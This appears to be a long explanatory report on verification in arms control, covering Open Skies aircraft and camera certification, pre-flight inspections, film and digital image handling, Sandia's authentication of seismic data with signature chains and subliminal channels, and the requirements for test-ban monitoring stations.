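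Stewart was more explicit in March 2016, in testimony quoted in Brookings' *The case for Open Skies*. He said that digital techniques let Russia collect "incredible foundational intelligence" on American infrastructure, bases and ports. The position of Admiral Cecil Haney, who commanded US nuclear forces, was less clear. In 2015 he said the flights did not significantly affect his command's capabilities, and Inside Defense described him as "unflappable" about the new sensor at a hearing in February 2016. But a House Foreign Affairs Committee statement opposing the upgrade quotes a letter in which he called the treaty a critical part of Russian intelligence collection against the United States.

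State Department and Joint Chiefs of Staff officials replied that the Russian sensors were within the treaty's scope and that the change from film to digital added no capability. The second claim was true of the resolution but overstated for the system as a whole. Spitzer accepts that colour and digital access made the images more useful, though for all parties. General Robin Rand, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said that the system could also collect many more images. None of this was grounds for refusing certification, because the treaty limits the images' resolution, not their usefulness.

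Another of Rand's objections did concern compliance. In a written answer to Congress, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, he warned that Russia could keep the raw image data and later use advanced software to sharpen it beyond the treaty limit. Vice Admiral Terry Benedict, who ran the Navy's strategic missile programme, was asked the same question and said he saw no significant concern. He noted that the resolution was similar to that of commercial satellite images and that the flights added little to Russia's other sources of intelligence. He may well have been right that the flights did little damage, but he did not say whether Russia could cheat in the way Rand described.

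The OSCC's decisions address this by requiring staff to process the images from a digital mission in front of inspectors from both sides, keep only files in the agreed format and erase everything else, including the raw data. The inspectors then check the erasure. The working group also intended that no image processing known at the time could make the resolution finer than 30 centimetres. For Rand's scheme to work, Russia would have to keep a secret copy of the raw data and sharpen it with a method that the experts had missed or that did not exist at the time.

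A secret copy is the harder of these to rule out. Inspectors can check that a disk they know about is empty, but the system could have written the same data to another disk. They would have to find that disk, or the wiring to it, when they examine the aircraft, and a small memory chip is much easier to hide than a camera.

The software required more trust than anything else in the certification. The owner had to document it for all parties, but documentation does not prove that the aircraft's computer runs the program described. Inspectors could ask for a hash of the installed program and compare it with the hash of an approved copy, but a rigged computer could report the expected hash whatever it was running. The test flight also would not have exposed a program that behaved differently on a certain date or over a certain place.

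### The Tu-214ON

The certification of Russia's Tu-214ON in September 2018 tested the rules mostly on matters other than measurement. Russia had built two of these new long-range aircraft to carry the OSDCAM 4060. The Aviationist's *Russia’s New Tu-214ON Open Skies Surveillance Aircraft Tracked Online* (2018) reports a first stage of certification flights at Kubinka in May, with inspectors on board. The main certification event took place there from 2 to 11 September. More than 70 experts from 23 states took part, according to Russian Aviation's *US certifies Russian Tu-214 aircraft for Open Skies Treaty flights* (2018).

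On the last day, 22 states signed the report, but the head of the US delegation refused. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Denies Russian Plane Permission for Reconnaissance Flights, Official Says* quotes Ryzhkov as saying that the delegation head gave no reasons except "direct instructions from Washington". Ryzhkov called the refusal a politically motivated violation of the treaty. The claim that it violated the treaty looks weak, because Annex D provides for disagreement and does not oblige any participant to sign.

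It is harder to say whether the United States had a technical reason. Steffan Watkins, a security analyst in Canada, said that it had none, because the aircraft carried the same camera as its predecessor. His argument is strong but not quite conclusive, because the camera's certified height can vary with the aircraft that carries it. Spitzer gives heights of 3,230 to 3,500 metres for the medium-altitude lenses across the three Russian aircraft types. Experts therefore had good reason to test the camera again on the Tu-214ON, but the other 22 states had seen the same tests and were satisfied.

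The US explanation came a week later. Andrea Thompson, the under secretary of state for arms control, told a Senate committee on 18 September that the government had needed to consult more technical experts. *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* (Reif 2018) points out that she did not say what they had discussed or why the government had not consulted them earlier. A State Department spokesperson told TASS, the Russian state news agency, that the United States had informed all parties that same day that it would approve the aircraft, though Reif dates the notice to 19 September.

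The United States signed on 24 September 2018, on the margins of an OSCC meeting in Vienna. Pentagon spokesman Eric Pahon announced the signature that day, and Ryzhkov confirmed it to TASS. Spitzer gives the date as 26 September, but both governments' statements are better evidence. A State Department official said the review had shown that the aircraft and its sensor met all treaty requirements, so the United States eventually accepted what the other participants had signed 13 days earlier.

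The delay did no practical harm, because a separate dispute between Georgia and Russia had stopped all treaty flights that year. The War Zone's *Russia’s New Surveillance Jet To Make First U.S. Visit* (2019) reports that one of the new aircraft flew over Spain in March 2019. But Congress had already made further approvals harder. A defence act that became law in August 2018 withheld money for OSCC decisions to certify infrared or radar sensors until the government could verify Russia's full compliance with the treaty.

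The United States also had reason not to withhold its signature for long. It was buying digital cameras for its own aircraft and in 2019 expected to present them for certification within two years. Russia could send experts to that certification and refuse to sign the report, giving no more explanation than the United States had given at Kubinka.

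## Checks before, during and after each flight

An owner can alter an aircraft after its certification, or send another of the same type that no foreign expert has examined. The *Treaty on Open Skies* therefore lets whichever side did not supply the aircraft inspect it before every flight. That side's representatives may also stay on board during the flight and watch the film being processed afterwards.

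In a typical visit, as UNIDIR describes it, the monitoring party's team arrives on the first day and the host inspects the aircraft. The second day allows time for an optional test flight and for agreeing the route. The observation flight takes place on the third day and may continue on the fourth. Technicians then develop and copy the film, and both sides sign a mission report before the team leaves on the fifth day.

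### Eight hours with the visiting aircraft

Both sides check the sensor covers as soon as the aircraft lands. According to the Russian Foreign Ministry's May 2020 questions and answers on the *Treaty on Open Skies*, some of these covers have external seals. If the aircraft stops in a third state on the way, that state must check them too.

Under Annex F, the host may then send up to ten inspectors aboard for up to eight hours. They must finish at least four hours before the observation flight. They check that the sensors, lenses and film match the certified ones, and that the aircraft carries no equipment that Article IV forbids.

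The inspectors have the same access as the experts at a certification, and they too may not damage or alter anything. But they have much better tools. At a certification, the owner can refuse most instruments. Before a flight, the host has a right to use all of these:

| Tool | What it can help to find |
|---|---|
| Borescope, a thin video probe | Objects in spaces too narrow for a person to look into |
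| X-ray and backscatter X-ray equipment | The contents of closed boxes and panels; backscatter works from one side only |
| Ultrasonic imaging equipment | Cavities and hidden layers in solid parts |
| Logic or data analyser | Digital signals passing between electronic components |
| Passive infrared sensors | Heat from equipment that is running |
| 35-millimetre camera | Differences from the photographs taken for the certification |

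Most of these tools are for finding hidden objects, which were the main worry in 1992. A hidden camera or radio receiver takes up space, uses power and needs a window or an antenna, so ten people with X-ray equipment have a good chance of finding it.

If the inspectors report a mismatch or a forbidden item, the monitoring party must show that the aircraft is in order, or the host may prohibit the flight. The aircraft must then leave promptly, but the cancelled flight does not count against either side's quota. If the inspectors find nothing wrong, both sides write a report, and by signing it, the host consents to the use of that aircraft.

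A host could abuse this power to keep out an unwelcome flight. Article VIII makes that harder by requiring the host to immediately record the facts behind a prohibition in the mission plan and to send all parties a written explanation within seven days. A state that refuses to sign a certification report, as the United States did at Kubinka, has no such duty.

To protect the monitoring party, both sides inventory the inspectors' tools, as they do at a certification. If the host cannot account for a tool after the inspection, the monitoring party may cancel the flight without it counting against its quota.

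### Another flight over the bars

An inspection can confirm that the right camera is in place, but not how sharp its pictures are. The side that did not supply the aircraft can therefore ask for a demonstration flight of up to two hours over a calibration target, which the host must provide near the airfield. The crew repeats the certification measurement, and the host processes the film nearby while the monitoring party's staff watch.

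Demonstration flights matter most for the sister aircraft that nobody examined at the certification. According to the US government's article-by-article analysis, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, these aircraft could face such flights if another party doubts their sensors.

If the host's test shows that a camera is too sharp, the host may propose a greater minimum height. Suppose a camera certified for 3,000 metres resolves 27-centimetre bars from that height. Leaving aside the correction for contrast, the host could ask for 3,000 × 30/27, or about 3,330 metres. Flying higher does not make a radar's images coarser, so the host may forbid the use of a radar that is too sharp. It may also prohibit the whole flight.

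When the host has supplied the aircraft, the monitoring party worries that a sensor may be too weak. If one is, the monitoring party may propose a lower flying height for a camera, accept substitute sensors, wait for a repair or cancel the flight. If the weak sensor is the radar, the monitoring party may also fly as planned and have the host pay for the radar's recording media.

A host might request a demonstration flight merely to use up the monitoring party's 96 hours. To prevent this, the treaty allows the monitoring party up to 24 extra hours whenever the host requests one. A state that requests a demonstration flight and then prohibits or cancels the observation flight must also refer the matter to the OSCC.

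UNIDIR expected demonstration flights to be rare, because an aircraft that has passed certification and has not changed since does not need one. But the host cannot be sure that nothing has changed, so it relies heavily on the eight-hour inspection. Either side may also ask the crew to fly over the target during the observation flight. This takes less time than a separate demonstration flight, but with a film camera the result comes too late to correct the height.

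### When the host supplies the aircraft

The Soviet Union made full access conditional on the host's right to supply its own aircraft, a right diplomats call the "taxi option". According to UNIDIR, the American and Soviet foreign ministers, James Baker and Eduard Shevardnadze, worked out this compromise in 1990.

The host must announce its choice within 24 hours of receiving notice of a flight. If the parties have agreed a schedule of flights for the quarter, it must choose within seven days of receiving the schedule and cannot change its decision later. Any aircraft it supplies must be able to cover at least half the planned distance without refuelling, so that the host cannot spoil a long flight by sending a short-range aircraft.

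When the host supplies the aircraft, it does not have to search for a hidden camera, but the monitoring party has to worry about sabotage. A host that wants poor pictures could put a lens slightly out of focus, load damaged film, or arrange for a camera to jam over a particular airfield.

The main protection is that the host's sensors must work at the maximum capability the treaty allows. For radar, the treaty also sets a minimum standard, so the smallest distance at which the host's radar can tell two reflectors apart must be between five and six metres.

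The monitoring party may inspect the aircraft too, but its rights are narrower:

| | Monitoring party's aircraft | Host's aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | The host | The monitoring party |
| Inspectors | Up to 10 | Up to 5 |
| Time | Up to 8 hours | Up to 8 hours |
| What they check | The whole aircraft, its sensors and associated equipment | The sensors and associated equipment |
| X-ray and similar tools | A right | No such right |
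| If the check fails | The host may prohibit the flight | The monitoring party may accept other sensors, fly anyway, wait for a repair or cancel |

The monitoring party does not need to search for extra cameras, because the host can photograph its own territory whenever it likes. But the lack of X-ray equipment is a weakness, because inspectors are not allowed to take the cameras apart and could miss a sabotaged part inside.

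During the flight, the monitoring party's representatives may direct the host's sensor operators. If they give notice beforehand, they may operate the sensors themselves, which makes it harder for the host's crew to miss a target on purpose. The host is then not responsible for poor images caused by how the representatives used the equipment, so after a bad flight the two sides might well disagree about whether the camera or its operator was at fault.

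If a sensor on the host's aircraft fails and the monitoring party cuts the flight short, the monitoring party decides whether the flight counts against the quotas. It may keep the images only if the flight counts, so it has to choose between keeping an incomplete set of images and trying again. A host that sabotages a sensor therefore cannot force the monitoring party to use up its quota, but it can gain time, because a new attempt requires at least another 72 hours' notice.

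Russia had insisted on the taxi option but soon used it less. In July 2002 it told the OSCC that it would normally let the other side bring an aircraft for flights from Ulan-Ude, in Siberia. In 2002 and 2003 it also gave up the option for three flights by France, Britain and the United States from near Moscow. UNIDIR attributes the Ulan-Ude decision to financial, logistical and technical reasons. A host that supplies the aircraft pays its operating costs, and Russia's only certified type at the time was the medium-range An-30. Cost is enough to explain the change, though Russia may also have come to trust its pre-flight inspections.

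### The monitors on board

When the monitoring party brings the aircraft, the host may send two flight monitors and an interpreter, plus one more monitor for each sensor control station. On short flights by smaller aircraft, the monitoring party does not have to accept more than two monitors and the interpreter.

The monitors may move about the aircraft during the flight, including the cockpit, and listen to its radio traffic. They may also watch the sensors at work and record their settings and the aircraft's altitude and course. Annex G lets them bring maps, charts and manuals but does not mention measuring instruments, so they have to rely on the aircraft's own instruments, which belong to the side they are monitoring. The chief monitor may use the aircraft's radio to talk to air traffic controllers, who can give the monitors an independent check on the route.

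A crew may leave the agreed route because of bad weather, a technical fault or a medical emergency. If this brings the aircraft below the minimum height for a sensor, the host may prohibit that sensor. If the aircraft goes more than 50 kilometres off course, the host may prohibit all sensors beyond that limit. These rules stop a crew from using a storm as an excuse to look more closely at a military base.

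### From the camera to the negative

After the flight, the crew removes the film from the cameras, and both sides watch as it is sealed in a container. If a laboratory arranged by the host develops the film, it must do so within three days of the aircraft's arrival at its exit airfield. If the monitoring party develops the film at home, it has ten days from the aircraft's departure. Either way, the other side may send two officials to watch the unsealing and every later step.

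Developer that is too weak or too warm could ruin the pictures, and an observer in the laboratory cannot see either fault. Annex K therefore requires the two sides to test the process first with a strip of 21 grey steps, like the one used to measure contrast at a certification. They run it through the machine and compare the darkness of each step with the figures the owner has declared for that film and process. Unless they agree otherwise, nobody may develop the mission film until the strip gives the right result.

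The observers may bring their own thermometers, stopwatches, litmus paper, acidity meters and instruments for measuring the darkness of film. Any party may also ask the owner for unexposed film, the chemicals and instructions, and run its own tests at home. The owner must supply these materials within 30 days.

Each roll of mission film carries its own 21 steps, either on an attached strip or at one end of the film, because a good test strip does not prove that the mission film went through the same process. After development, both sides examine these steps on the original and on the copy. If someone had weakened the developer after the first test, the steps on the roll would probably show it.

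### Who gets the pictures

When there is only one negative, the monitoring party keeps it. The host may have a copy of all or part of it, which the laboratory must make immediately and hand to the host's officials.

Some aircraft carry two identical cameras and produce two original negatives. The side that did not supply the aircraft chooses which negative to keep, so if the aircraft's owner wanted to give the other side a worse one, it would not know which to spoil.

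Any other party may also buy first-generation copies of the data, according to the Congressional Research Service. Within seven days of leaving, the monitoring party sends every party a report giving the flight's time, route and sensors, so the others know what they can order. The data are not classified, but only state agencies may have them, and only for the treaty's purposes.

The Soviet Union had insisted on equal access to information, but Russia later complained that the arrangement worked against it. According to its Foreign Ministry, NATO states could share their pictures of Russia with one another, but they did not fly over each other, so Russia had nobody to get pictures of NATO territory from.

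The host's copy is the most important one for verification. If the monitoring party altered a picture to support a false accusation, the host could produce its own copy, and other states could compare the two. They could make the same comparison if the host dismissed a genuine picture as a forgery. BITS (2018), a research centre in Berlin, credits this joint control of the recording and processing with giving the images a high degree of authenticity. The parties authenticated the images this way without cryptography.

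Parties can still disagree about what authentic pictures mean. The Russian Foreign Ministry said that 19 flights in the summer of 2014 had "convincingly proved" that Russia was not massing forces on the Ukrainian border. Other parties could obtain the pictures and check what the cameras had recorded. But the pictures could not show what had been there the day before each flight, and UNIDIR notes that a host has enough warning of a flight to hide movable equipment.

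### What replaced film, and where the chain is weakest

Digital cameras made the physical handling of the data easier. Scott Simmons told the OSCE review conference in 2010 that the recording media now cost less than a thousandth as much as in 2005. With DVDs and a common file format, any of the 34 parties could share the images by passing a disc. The main steps changed as follows:

| Film | Digital images |
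|---|---|
| A sealed roll of film | Data on a hard drive or other recording medium |
| Technicians develop the roll with both sides present | Software converts the raw data with both sides present |
| A strip of 21 grey steps tests the chemicals | Inspectors check the conversion software |
| The original negative remains as evidence | Staff keep the converted files and erase the raw data |

The software that turns the camera's signals into files is the weakest part of this chain, because it could process test images correctly and still alter pictures taken near a certain base. A film-developing machine, by contrast, treats a test strip and a picture of an airfield in the same way, so a good strip is strong evidence that the film will come out properly.

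The pre-flight tools are not much help against this kind of hidden function, which designers of AI chips also have to worry about. An X-ray image of a computer looks the same whichever program it runs. A logic analyser can record signals only on the wires inspectors connect it to, and only while it is connected, so a program could wait to act until the aircraft was in the air.

The kind of risk again depends on who supplied the aircraft. On the monitoring party's aircraft, the software might secretly keep a copy of the raw data, as General Rand feared. On the host's aircraft, it might blur a few pictures or remove some vehicles before saving the first file. A representative could operate the camera and still see only what the host's software put on the screen.

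The older safeguards protect poorly against such changes. Joint processing on the ground would start with data the program had already altered. Choosing between two sets of files would not help if the same program had produced both. Erasing the raw data could even destroy evidence of dishonest processing.

For radar, the treaty lets the side that did not supply the aircraft receive the data before anyone has turned them into an image, and do the processing itself. That side then doesn't have to trust the other's image-processing software, though it still has to trust the radar that recorded the data.

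A state with a satellite picture of the same base from the same day might notice vehicles missing from the aerial image. Slight deliberate blurring would be harder to prove, because haze or a vibrating camera could have the same effect.

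## Proving sensor data genuine without giving the sensor a way to spy

Open Skies crews authenticate their pictures by letting both sides watch every step from the camera to the copies. Nobody can watch a seismometer that sits at the bottom of a borehole for years, so its data must include proof that they are genuine. Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, faced this problem in the early 1970s while planning seismic stations on Soviet soil to monitor compliance with a proposed ban on all nuclear tests.

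The stations had to be inside the Soviet Union because a small explosion, or one muffled by an underground cavity, may cause a tremor too faint to detect from abroad. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989), detecting such tests requires a network of stations 100 to 1,000 kilometres apart.

Gustavus Simmons, who worked on the problem at Sandia, describes each side's requirements in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* (1988). The Soviet Union had to be able to read everything a station sent, so that the United States could not use the station to send home information that the treaty did not cover. The United States had to be sure that the Soviet Union, though able to read the messages, could not forge one. This was apparently the first time anyone had needed authentication without secrecy.

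### Encrypting everything

Encryption uses a secret key to turn a message into what look like random digits, and in traditional systems the same key turns them back. If a station encrypted all its data with a key that only the Americans knew, they could detect a Soviet forgery, because made-up digits would almost certainly decrypt to nonsense. But the Soviet Union could not read the data, so it could not tell seismic readings from a spy's report.

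*The Use of Public Key Cryptography in Communication System Design* (Adleman and Rivest, 1978) describes an attempt to fix this design. The Soviet Union would record the encrypted transmissions, and the United States would hand over each month's key at the end of the month. The Soviet Union could then confirm that the station had sent only seismic data, but it might not discover a stolen secret until weeks after it had been sent. This delay was unsatisfactory, and handing over keys more often would have made managing them unacceptably risky.

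The United States objected to secrecy just as firmly when it was doing the monitoring. Its negotiators insisted that the SALT II arms treaty bar both sides from encrypting missile-test data where this would impede verification, according to *Cryptology Goes Public* (Kahn, 1979).

### Readable data with a coded check

In 1972 Simmons and two colleagues, R. E. D. Stewart and P. A. Stokes, found a compromise. The station would send its readings unencrypted, followed by a much shorter encrypted check value, called an authenticator. Cryptographers now call such a value a message authentication code.

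Simmons compares the calculation to one that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, used for money transfers. The bank's computer splits a message into blocks of 64 bits, b₁ to bₙ, and works through them in order:

cᵢ = E(bᵢ ⊕ cᵢ₋₁)

E means encryption with the secret key, and ⊕ means comparing two blocks bit by bit, writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. The first step uses a secret starting value, c₀, and each later step uses the result of the one before. The last result, cₙ, is the authenticator, which therefore depends on every bit of the message. A recipient who has the key and the starting value repeats the calculation and compares the result with the authenticator. Anyone else has to guess, with one chance in 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, of being right.

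The host could read the seismic data at once but not the authenticator, which might conceal a message. The monitoring party would therefore hand over the key afterwards so that the host could recalculate the authenticator from the data. A match was reassuring because, to hide a message, the monitoring party would have had to find a key that turned those readings into the value carrying the message. A host that wanted to forge data faced the same kind of search, so both sides relied on such searches being too hard.

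If the station used a new key for each small block of data and the monitoring party released each key as soon as its block arrived, the host would wait for the key only slightly longer than a signal's round trip over a satellite link. Until the key arrived, the host still had to trust the monitoring party, which took no matching risk. Giving the host the key in advance would have removed the wait but let the host forge data.

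Sandia National Laboratories built an authentication device into its National Seismic Station, an unattended station it developed in less than 18 months in the late 1970s. The device calculated a new authenticator for each second of data, changed its key automatically, and stored enough keys for several years. According to Sandia, the device's circuits sat in the borehole near the seismometers, behind a shield against probing, and destroyed their keys if anyone tried to raise the borehole package.

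An authenticator can also be very short. Skogmo (1989), in *TRACE*, describes a protected television camera that adds only ten bits to its data. A forger would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing the right value, and would have to guess again for the next message. A shorter authenticator also leaves less room for a hidden message, so its length is a compromise between one side's fear of forgery and the other's fear of spying.

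### Public keys ended the wait

Public-key cryptography, first published in 1976, let the host read everything immediately. As Adleman and Rivest explained, the United States could lock a private key inside the station and give the Soviet Union the matching public key. The Soviet Union could then decrypt the transmissions but not forge new ones.

In the version Simmons describes, the station encrypts its readings together with its identification number, the date, the time and a message number. Anyone with the public key can decrypt the result, and if the expected details appear, the message is genuine. The host can read each message before passing it on. The private key is stored in the borehole package, which erases the key if anyone tampers with the package.

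But the United States would have created the private key, so the Soviet Union could still dismiss an incriminating record as an American forgery, just as it could with a shared secret key. Simmons thought this was acceptable if the United States only needed to convince itself, as in 1962, when it resumed tests in the atmosphere after the Soviet Union had broken a joint moratorium. The scheme would be inadequate if the United States wanted to persuade the United Nations or its NATO allies.

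A station could instead generate its own private key and never reveal it. Other states would then have to take the builder's word that the device could not give its owner a copy.

### Chaining the signatures

Sandia's researchers considered making one private key from secret contributions by the monitoring party, the host and an arbiter, so that none of them would know the whole key. According to Simmons, the difficulty lay in trusting the equipment, not in the logic, since somebody would have had to build the device that combined the contributions.

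They settled on a chain of signing boxes. Each party builds its own box, containing a private key that only that party knows, and gives everyone the matching public key. The readings pass through the boxes one after another, and each box encrypts what it receives from the one before.

A chain of two boxes shows how this works. The example uses RSA, a public-key scheme that Rivest, Adi Shamir and Adleman invented, with numbers far too small for real use. An RSA box raises a number to a secret power and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a published number. Anyone can reverse this with a published power, which is 3 for both boxes here. Suppose that 2 means "no tremor", 3 means "tremor", and no other message is valid. The station records a tremor:

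| Step | Who can do it | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitoring party's box signs | Monitoring party | 3⁷ = 2,187, divided by 33 | Remainder 9 |
| The host's box signs | Host | 9²⁷, divided by 55 | Remainder 4 |
| A reader reverses the host's step | Anyone | 4³ = 64, divided by 55 | Remainder 9 |
| A reader reverses the monitoring party's step | Anyone | 9³ = 729, divided by 33 | Remainder 3 |

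The station transmits 4, and everyone can work back to 3. Only the powers 7 and 27 are secret.

To report "no tremor", the host needs a number that gives 2 in the last step. That number is 29, but calculating it requires raising 2 to the power of 7, an exponent only the monitoring party knows. A monitoring party that wants to invent a tremor can turn 3 into 9 by itself, but it needs the host's power of 27 to turn 9 into 4. With numbers this small, either side could try every possibility, so real keys have hundreds of digits. A real message would also include the time and a message number, so that the host could not record the signal for a quiet day and play it back later.

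If the monitoring party shows the 4 to a third state, the host cannot easily dismiss it as an invention, because only the host's key could have produced it. In a chain with two boxes, however, the host could publish its own secret power and then argue that the monitoring party, which now knew both, had forged the record. A third box from an arbiter defeats this argument, because the monitoring party would still know only two of the three secrets. Records that other states had received before the host published its power would count against the host in any case.

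The parties can use different algorithms and key lengths, so nobody has to accept a rival's cryptography for its own box. In a chain, a weak algorithm mainly endangers the party that chose it. Being able to choose an algorithm has some value even within one government. The notice *Seismic Data Authenticator* describes a 1992 report on Sandia's third-generation device, in which the laboratory's Bill Payne criticized algorithms supplied by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking service.

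Simmons stated the general result in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988). Each participant needs to trust only the part of the chain that it contributed, and the participants can forge a record undetected only if all of them collude. The data stay open to everyone, and the parties can prove to outsiders that a record is authentic. In the worst case for the monitoring party, where all the others conspire and give away their keys, it would still know which records were genuine but could no longer prove that it had not forged them.

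The designs compare as follows:

| Design | When the host can read everything | Who can forge | Can the monitoring party convince a third state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data encrypted with a secret key | When it receives the key, perhaps a month later | Monitoring party | No |
| Readable data with an authenticator | Readings at once, authenticator when it receives the key | Monitoring party | No |
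| Public-key signature with the monitoring party's private key | At once | Monitoring party | No |
| Chain of two boxes | At once | Both parties together | Yes, unless the host gives away its key |
| Chain of three or more boxes | At once | All parties together | Yes, unless all the others give away their keys |

The last column matters most in a treaty with many parties. Another Sandia paper, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), recommended public-key authentication for such treaties, and test-ban stations now sign their data.

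### A message hidden in the choice of signature

Even when a host can decrypt every message and finds only seismic readings, the signature itself can carry a hidden message. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons (1985) says that he first thought of it as a way to cheat in the kind of system that Sandia was designing for treaties.

The hidden channel depends on signature schemes that allow more than one valid signature for the same message. If there are two, the device can send the first to mean 0 and the second to mean 1, and an accomplice who knows the device's secrets can tell which it sent. The host decrypts the message, finds exactly the agreed reading, and accepts it. Unless the host can break the underlying cipher, it may not even be able to discover that the channel exists.

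Other schemes have an enormous number of valid signatures for each message and can hide much more. In the two that Simmons analysed in this paper, the hidden message could be as long as the open one. John Pollard broke one of them within about a week of Simmons's talk, but the other still showed that the danger was practical. Simmons (1998) later estimated in *The history of subliminal channels* that the most popular schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits per signature. At 200 bits, a station that signed its data every second could secretly send about two megabytes a day, as much text as several novels.

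Simmons traces the discovery to a plan the United States was considering in 1978, which would have let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. A device in each silo would send a signed report that the Soviet Union could verify and the United States could not forge. By his account, the Soviet Union would have built the cryptographic part of the device. Ten bits hidden in each report have 1,024 combinations, enough to give every silo its own number, so the Soviet Union could have learned which silos to target.

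Parts of this story are doubtful. Simmons wrote it down about 20 years later, partly from notes he no longer understood, and readers have struggled to reconstruct how the leak would have worked. He connected the plan with a SALT II limit of 100 Minuteman missiles, but later readers have doubted that the treaty required such a cut, and he may have confused the Minuteman with the newer MX missile. He also recalled that the NSA thought the leak would be easy to prevent in practice. The doubts concern the history more than the mathematics, because the 1985 paper shows how such a channel works.

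The problem persisted after the 1970s. In *Public-key Data Authentication for Treaty Verification*, Draelos and Goldsmith describe a Sandia module for treaty monitoring that used the US government's Digital Signature Standard. That standard's algorithm permits a subliminal channel, according to *Subliminal Channels in the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)* (1993), which circulated on a cryptography mailing list. There is no sign that the module used such a channel, but a host could not have ruled it out by checking the signatures.

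Ordinary RSA, as in the example of the two boxes, allows only one valid signature for each message, which would leave the device nothing to choose. The host would still have to check that the scheme really worked this way. In the simplest case that Simmons describes, the host believes that the device has one secret encryption key, but it has two, and the public key decrypts the output of both.

### Letting the host scramble the choice

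Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, proposed instead that the host alter the messages as well as read them, in a way that destroys any hidden content but leaves the proof of origin intact.

In his authentication system, the monitoring party asks the device random questions that only the holder of the private key can answer. All messages pass through the host, which multiplies the device's numbers by random numbers of its own. This removes any pattern the device built into them, but the monitoring party can still check the answers. The host can also scramble the questions, so that the monitoring party cannot use them to send the device secret instructions.

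This system has a serious drawback for a treaty, because the answers convince only the party asking the questions at the time. The monitoring party cannot later show them to a third state as proof. The two ends must also exchange several rounds of questions and answers for each message, which is awkward for a remote station that transmits continuously.

Desmedt therefore also designed a signature that other states could check later. The device first chooses a random number and gives the host an encrypted copy, which commits the device to its choice. The host then chooses a second random number. The device multiplies the two, uses the result in its signature, and reveals its number so the host can check the calculation. Since neither side controls the result, the device cannot use it to encode a message. Desmedt admitted this version was less practical, and it also requires the host to take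 part in making every signature.

Some small leaks remain. A device could send one bit by deliberately giving a wrong answer that makes the host stop the exchange, but the host would notice. It could also hide a little information in its public key, though only once, because the key stays the same. Desmedt's mathematics does not cover physical signals, such as slight variations in transmission timing, and he cites earlier work by Simmons for a way to block them.

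Scrambling the questions also requires choosing which side bears the risk if someone breaks the encryption behind the commitments. In one version of the procedure, the monitoring party could then send hidden messages to the device, while in the other the host could forge data.

In 1988, Simmons and Desmedt announced solutions to different problems. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* presents the chain as a complete technical solution, while Desmedt wrote that authentication without secrecy had remained unsolved because of subliminal channels. The chain prevents forgery, but a box in it could still leak information through its choice of signature. Desmedt's procedures address this leak but do not by themselves stop a monitoring party that kept a copy of the private key from forging records.

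### If the sensor is wrong

Simmons began his 1988 paper by assuming that a sound system for collecting the data already existed, and that someone could cheat only by manipulating the data afterwards. For a seismic station, this means that the seismometer works properly and its true output reaches the first signing box.

The chain depends heavily on this assumption because all the boxes sign readings from the same instrument. If the host built a seismometer that failed to record certain tremors, every box would sign the false readings. If the monitoring party built one that could fake a tremor on command, the host's own box would help certify false evidence against the host. In both cases, a third state would find every signature valid and would have more reason to believe the false record than if nobody had signed it.

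Physical protection closes only part of this gap. Sandia put its authenticator close to the seismometers, and Skogmo's enclosure was meant to stop anyone from substituting another signal for the camera's. Neither measure helps against a fault the builder put in the equipment, or against someone who holds a photograph in front of the lens.

A monitoring party that built the seismometer could also use it to spy. The last digits of a seismic reading are mostly random noise, and the party could have the seismometer replace them with a coded message before the data reached any signing box. In Simmons's account, the host checks for hidden information by decrypting the transmitted message and confirming that it matches what the host expected. But nobody can predict seismic noise to the last digit, and even a second seismometer next to the first would record slightly different noise. The host could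 insist on rounding off the last digits, but the monitoring party might then lose the faint signals it installed the station to detect.

The signing boxes raise a similar problem. A host would want to open a foreign box to look for a hidden microphone or radio, but a box that erases its keys when opened would then need new ones from its owner. The host would then have to worry about what else the owner had changed.

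## How test-ban stations are specified, certified and made to sign their data

Sandia's plans would have put American signing boxes on Soviet soil, where the Soviet Union could not have opened them without erasing their keys. The test-ban negotiators avoided much of this problem through Article IV of the CTBT, under which the state that hosts a monitoring facility or takes responsibility for it also owns and operates it. The provision for taking responsibility covers places such as Antarctica, where the United States runs several stations.

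To protect the other states, the treaty places the whole network under the authority of the Technical Secretariat, whose work the PTS does until the treaty enters into force. The treaty's Protocol requires hosts to follow the security and authentication rules in the network's operational manuals. Hosts must also let the secretariat's staff in to check equipment and communication links, and must change anything that falls short of the agreed requirements.

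The organisation pays to build and run most stations, including the cost of authenticating their data. For the 120 auxiliary seismic stations, which send data only on request from Vienna, the host pays for regular operation, maintenance and physical security. According to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025), the organisation's regular budget covers only the transmission and authentication of these stations' data, including the computers used for this. Some developing countries have struggled with the costs, and the European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have helped keep their stations running.

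The organisation's budgets from 1997 to 2025 totalled about $3.1 billion, of which some $560 million was for installing and upgrading stations. By the end of 2025 the PTS had certified 293 stations and 14 laboratories, or 307 of the 337 planned facilities. It certified an American infrasound station at Palmer Station in Antarctica on 5 October 2026, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*. That brings the total to 308 if nothing else has changed.

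### Minimum performance instead of a maximum

Open Skies limits how sharp a sensor's pictures may be. The test-ban standard instead sets a minimum, because the main worry is that a host's sensor will miss something. Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012), in *CTBTO*, a chapter for a seismologists' handbook, give the requirements for a seismic station, which date from May 1997. They include:

| Feature | Minimum requirement |
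|---|---|
| Position | In a borehole or an underground vault |
| Frequencies recorded | 0.02 to 16 cycles per second |
| Readings | At least 40 per second |
| Seismometer's own noise | 10 decibels below the quietest natural ground noise at the site |
| Range between weakest and strongest signal | 120 decibels |
| Calibration | Within 5% in amplitude |
| Clock | Within 10 milliseconds |
| Delay before data reach Vienna | No more than 5 minutes |
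| Storage at the station or national data centre | At least 7 days |
| Data availability | At least 98% |

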